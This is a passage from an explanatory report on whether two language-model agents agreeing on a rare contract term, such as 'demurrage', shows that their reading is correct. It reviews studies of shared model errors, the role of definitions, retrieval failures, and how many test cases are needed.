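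No published study seems to sort the mistakes that pairs of models share by how rare the subject is. *The Alignment Paradox* compares obscure and well-known facts, but only within individual models. Researchers could ask many models the same open questions about famous and obscure entities and count how often their wrong answers match. For a baseline, they could compare one model's wrong answer about a basketball player's birthplace with another model's wrong answer about a different player's. If those matched as often as wrong answers about the same player, the models would be sharing a default city rather than a mistaken belief about a particular player.

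### What agreement can certify

Two models agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake. On questions with one right answer, the chance that an answer they agree on is correct is therefore

both right / (both right + both wrong with the same answer)

The table applies this to three invented sets of 100 questions. When both models are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time in the first two sets, as on HELM, and 5% of the time in the third.

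| Questions | Both right | Both wrong | Both wrong, same answer | Agreed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subjects | 90 | 5 | 3 | 97% |
| Rare subjects, shared mistakes | 20 | 60 | 36 | 36% |
| Rare subjects, scattered mistakes | 20 | 60 | 3 | 87% |

Because models are less accurate about obscure entities, agreement between them can be good evidence that an answer is correct for common subjects but poor evidence for rare ones, even if the models are no more likely to share their mistakes on rare subjects. A check that works for "cargo" may not work for "demurrage". Agreement is more informative when the models answer in their own words and there are many plausible wrong answers.

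Asking more models doesn't reliably solve the problem. On the questions about Colombian law, the majority answer of the 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but voting didn't reliably select the correct answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that polling didn't consistently improve accuracy on five tests, even with 25 times as much computation. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to consensus, but mainly where wrong answers scatter, as in the last row of the table.

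Disagreement is more useful, because if a question has only one right answer, two different answers show that at least one model is wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) flags an answer from one model when a second model gives it a low probability, which can reveal errors that the first model makes confidently. This method would probably not flag the answer in the shipowner example, because model B also gives Onassis the highest probability.

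When two agents give the same answer about a rare term, they probably share an assumption on that point. The assumption may still be wrong, and the agents may disagree on the next question about the term. If both answer that a port allows five free days, they can draft a clause without dispute even if the port's rules allow only three.

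## Agreeing on a rare term: definitions, documents and tests

Many important contract terms are ordinary words with a special meaning, such as "material" in "material breach". Language models often disagree about how such words apply to particular facts. The contract's definition usually helps, but the models may then disagree about the words in the definition, and an agent may never see it. Two firms that depend on a term can learn more by testing both of their models on it than from any general score.

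### How rare the terms in agreements are

In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) analysed about 10 million words and found much more rare jargon in contracts than in nine other kinds of written and spoken English. Adams Drafting's *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don’t Already Know*, by a drafting specialist, treats the finding as unsurprising.

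Words that are rare in everyday English can be common in contracts, and so familiar to a model trained on many contracts. In *Readable Contracts Part 4*, Schiess (2022) counted archaic words in 1.1 million words of commercial contracts. "Herein" appeared 1,093 times and "witnesseth" 21 times, or about 990 and 19 times per million words.

Other terms look familiar. In *Developing a contracts law keyword list (CLKL) for academic legal education*, Alasmary (2026) searched 20 contract-law textbooks for words that occur unusually often compared with other legal texts. Removing names, abbreviations and a few words with obvious meanings left 1,367 candidates. Alasmary then removed every word on standard lists of general and academic English, which left 747. So about 620 of the candidates, or 45%, were words that an advanced learner of English should already know.

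Some of those 620 probably keep their everyday meaning in contract law, so 45% isn't the share of terms with a special sense. But the remaining 747 include "discharge", which in contract law means the ending of a contract and in medicine usually means letting a patient leave. "Privity" and "obligee" are on the same list and are rare in any sense. The counts combine all of a word's senses, so they can't show how often "discharge" appears in its contractual sense in a model's training data.

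### How often models read the same text differently

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked whether the policy covered each loss. One version of Llama never answered "covered", while two others always did. GPT-4 found 77 of the losses covered and Llama 3.3 70B found 59, so they must have disagreed on at least 18 disputes, or 13%.

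Individual models were also inconsistent. The researchers phrased each question in nine ways, for example by asking "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?". A model gave the same verdict all nine times in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. But some phrasings contained double negatives that confuse people too, most of the models were small, and all are now old. The researchers also took each verdict from the first word of the answer, so the models could not reason in writing before giving it.

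Newer models still disagree when they apply the same rules. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, as judges of customer-support conversations. It measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between models from different providers, kappa averaged 0.71 when the rules were in English and 0.55 when they were in Korean. When the models had to write a rationale before the verdict, it rose to 0.78 in English and 0.64 in Korean. Repeated requests to one model gave a kappa of 0.74 to 0.97, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. Some of the rest came from how literally the models read the rules. In 36 cases where a client described an exception indirectly, the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across models.

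In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) looked for the facts on which models' readings of a law diverge. They had nine models each turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions, joined by operators such as "and" and "or". They then matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees and used a solver, a program that searches through logical combinations, to find every set of facts for which two trees gave different results. Only about half of the 304 pairs of trees with enough structure in common always gave the same result.

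A single unusual combination of facts is enough to make two trees differ, so this doesn't mean that the models would disagree about half of all real cases. Some of the combinations matter, though. One was a system that infers people's race from their faces and is for sale to police forces. Four models' trees classified it as prohibited under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and four classified it as allowed. The two groups differed on whether an exception for law enforcement stands alone or applies only to lawfully acquired data, which commentators on the Act also dispute.

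Models can disagree even more about broad principles. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement usually fell when the researchers told all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly.

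None of these studies measured how rare the disputed words were, and most are clearly common. Purushothama and colleagues discuss a court case about whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park. The studies show that models can disagree about where a familiar word stops applying, but not whether they disagree more about rare words such as "demurrage".

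### Familiar words with a special meaning

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) comes closest to testing rarity. Wu and Xiao invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, using three types of word, and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often two models answered wrongly when they weren't given the definitions.

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
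|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The redefined common words caused more errors than the invented words, even though an invented word is as rare as a word can be. One likely reason is that models interpret an unfamiliar word from the surrounding text, but apply the usual meaning of a familiar word because it seems to fit.

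Real contracts contain the same problem. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The capital letter is the only sign in that clause that the word has a narrow meaning. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. It answered wrongly when given only the clause, and correctly when also given the definition.

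The models' answers gave little sign that anything was missing. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek the questions about made-up vocabulary ten more times, it repeated 93 of its 229 original errors all ten times. For redefined common words, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An agent therefore can't rely on low confidence as a signal to look up a definition.

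The two models also tended to miss the same questions. DeepSeek missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. These figures don't measure how often the models chose the same wrong option, but two agents that both assumed the usual meaning of a word would agree with each other and misread the contract.

### Whether a definition restores agreement

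On the made-up vocabulary, the original definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. Wu and Xiao report accuracy rather than agreement, but their figures limit how often DeepSeek and GPT-6 Astra could have disagreed on the 456 questions that both answered. Without a definition, exactly one of them was wrong on about 18% of the questions, so they disagreed on at least that many. With a short explanation drawn from the source, their error rates fell to 2.9% and 1.8%, so they disagreed on at most 4.7%.

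The explanation has to come from the source. When DeepSeek wrote its own explanation of each term, its accuracy rose only to 71%, because the explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. If the buyer's agent and the shipping firm's agent each define "demurrage" from memory, comparing their definitions might reveal a difference, but neither agent would learn what the word means in the contract.

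Some models also revert to a word's familiar sense even when they are given a new definition. In 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning for a word, GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. Two agents could therefore be given the same definition and only one of them apply it.

Definitions helped less in real contracts, where they raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on 1,500 questions from 79% to 84%. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a blacked-out exhibit. Faulty questions may account for other errors. Models had drafted the answer keys, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13.

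Relevant facts in the prompt may not be enough if a model lacks the background knowledge to use them. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant signs. Diagnosis requires much more of this knowledge than applying a contract term, so the comparison is loose.

### Why the definition's own words matter

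A definition replaces one term with several others, and models can disagree about those. Every dispute in the insurance study came with a definition. One policy defined "vehicle damage" as loss or damage to the car or to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". The policyholder's satellite navigation system broke in an accident while it was in the car, so the dispute became whether it was an "accessory".

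The same could happen with a clause that defines demurrage as "the charge for each day that a container stays at the terminal after the free days end". Every word in it is common, but the agents might still disagree about whether the day of unloading counts, whether a day counts if a strike closes the gates, and whether a container on a lorry in the exit queue has left the terminal.

The definition still helps if the models agree more about "day" and "stays" than they did about "demurrage". Numbers and lists leave the least room for dispute. An agent needs less judgment to check whether a name is in Exhibit A than to decide whether a delay is "reasonable".

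More detailed instructions can also make disagreement harder to see. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and Srinivasan (2026) had four models categorise 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture docket. Criteria written by an expert suppressed the models' deeper differences in interpretation without resolving them. Two agents might likewise choose the same label for different reasons, then disagree on the next case.

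### Whether each agent finds the definition

An agent working with a long contract often sees only the passages that a search system retrieves. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. If two agents each found the definition 40% of the time, independently of each other, both would find it in 16% of cases, neither in 36%, and only one in 48%. Agents that search the same contract with similar tools would succeed and fail together more often, but sometimes only one would find the definition.

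Rare terms are also a problem for search systems that compare embeddings, because the system has to represent the term well to find the right passage. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the answer to a question appeared in the first ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The table shows their results on PopQA for obscure entities (frequency of 10 to 100) and famous ones (frequency above 10,000).

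| Search method | Obscure entities | Famous entities |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| NV-Embed, which compares embeddings | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| RPDR, which adds training on obscure entities | 74.5% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed was far better than word matching for famous entities but worse for obscure ones. To close the gap, Zhang and colleagues generated questions about obscure entities and kept those that a second model could reconstruct from their embeddings, expecting these to be the easiest to learn from. The search model they trained on these questions was good at telling apart plain but easily confused names, such as John X and John XIX. It still struggled with unusual spellings, for which word matching worked better.

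By the same logic, an exact-word search should easily find the definition of "demurrage", since the word is distinctive and probably appears in few clauses. It would do worse with "Term" or "Products", which can appear on every page. The two firms can avoid the problem by sending both agents the same definition along with the clause, so that neither has to search.

### A test for one term

The firms first have to choose which terms to test. Rarity is a poor guide, because when Wu and Xiao ranked questions by how rare the term was, the ranking predicted models' errors only slightly better than chance in most of their tests. A better starting point is the contract's list of defined terms, plus any other word that decides who pays. The list may be short. According to a study cited in *Readable Contracts, part 2*, an earlier column in Schiess's series, courts had interpreted or defined only 3%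 of the words in a standard contract for buying property.

The next step is to write cases on both sides of the term's boundary. Suppose the clause reads, "The buyer pays $150 for each day a container stays at the terminal after five free days." The firms could begin with cases like these.

| Case | Does the buyer owe demurrage? |
|---|---|
| The container leaves three days after unloading | No |
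| It leaves nine days after unloading | Yes |
| It leaves on the sixth day because a strike closed the gates on the fifth | The firms must decide |
| It joins the exit queue on the fifth day and passes the gate after midnight | The firms must decide |

Writing the cases is useful in itself, because it may show that the people who negotiated the clause never settled what it means. Without cases on both sides, the test can also produce meaningless agreement. The two versions of Llama that always answered "covered" agreed on all 138 insurance disputes.

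Vernie and Grabmair's method could supply further cases. Each model would write out the conditions under which demurrage is due, and a solver would find the facts on which the two sets of conditions give different answers. Once the firms have written the correct answers, a small, cheap model can also help find the hard cases. Wu and Xiao ranked their contract questions by the probability that a small open model gave to the correct answer, treating those with the lowest probability as the hardest. GPT-5.6 Terra was wrong on 1.0% of the questions in the easiest fifth of the range and 52.3% of those in the hardest fifth.

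Both models then classify every case in a fresh session, using exactly the text the agents will see in use. Each model should judge each case several times and in more than one wording, because two models may disagree no more often than one model disagrees with itself. If a model departs from its usual verdict 2% of the time, two copies of it will disagree on about 4% of cases, or 12 out of 300.

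The firms should report each term's result separately from any overall score, because an average would hide it. An invented report for "demurrage" might look like this.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall similarity of the two models' representations | 0.83 |
| Ordinary cases on which the models disagree | 0 of 300 |
| Boundary cases on which they disagree | 14 of 100 |
| Boundary cases on which one model disagrees with itself | 3 of 100 |
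| Boundary cases on which both give the same wrong answer | 6 of 100 |

The models in this example can handle routine shipments, but the firms would need to rewrite the clause or have a person decide the disputed cases. They could not have learned either of these things from the first row.

### How many cases are enough

The firms have to write cases because random sentences contain too few uses of a rare term. A term that appears once in 10,000 sentences is expected only 0.1 times in 1,000 sentences. Such a term isn't especially rare. Schiess found that everyday English averages 17 words per sentence, so one use in 10,000 sentences is about six per million words. Wordsworth (2018) reports in *Embolden* that the *Oxford English Dictionary* puts "embolden" below one per million.

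With cases written for the purpose, the firms can calculate what a clean result rules out. If the models disagree on a share *p* of all cases, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of seeing no disagreement is 4.9%. So if 300 cases produce no disagreement, the firms can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

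| Cases without any disagreement | Upper limit on the disagreement rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single disagreement in 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The cases have to be independent. Thirty situations in ten wordings each make 300 prompts, but if the wording hardly matters, they count as little more than 30 cases and the limit is closer to 9.5%. The limit also applies only to the kind of case the firms sampled. To estimate how often the agents will disagree in daily business, the firms should draw cases at random from past shipments. Boundary cases are for finding problems, and their disagreement rate will be much higher than in ordinary trade because the firms choose them for being difficult.

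### What the test misses

Comparing two models can't reveal an error that both make. Vernie and Grabmair found such an error in the models' reading of the EU directive on unfair contract terms. The directive says that a term drafted in advance counts as not individually negotiated, but a term can also fail to be negotiated in other ways. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 both treated advance drafting as part of the definition, so comparing them would have shown no difference on that point. Answers written by the people who negotiated the clause can catch a shared error like this if the answer to one of the cases depends on that point.

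The test also gives no information about situations it omits. If one shipment in 1,000 involves a container that customs officers have sealed, a random sample of 300 past shipments has only a 26% chance of including one. If the firms make up the cases instead, they may not think to include one. The contract could require the agents to refer any unfamiliar situation to a person, but an agent would first have to recognise it as unfamiliar. Wu and Xiao's results suggest that it often wouldn't when the words look ordinary.
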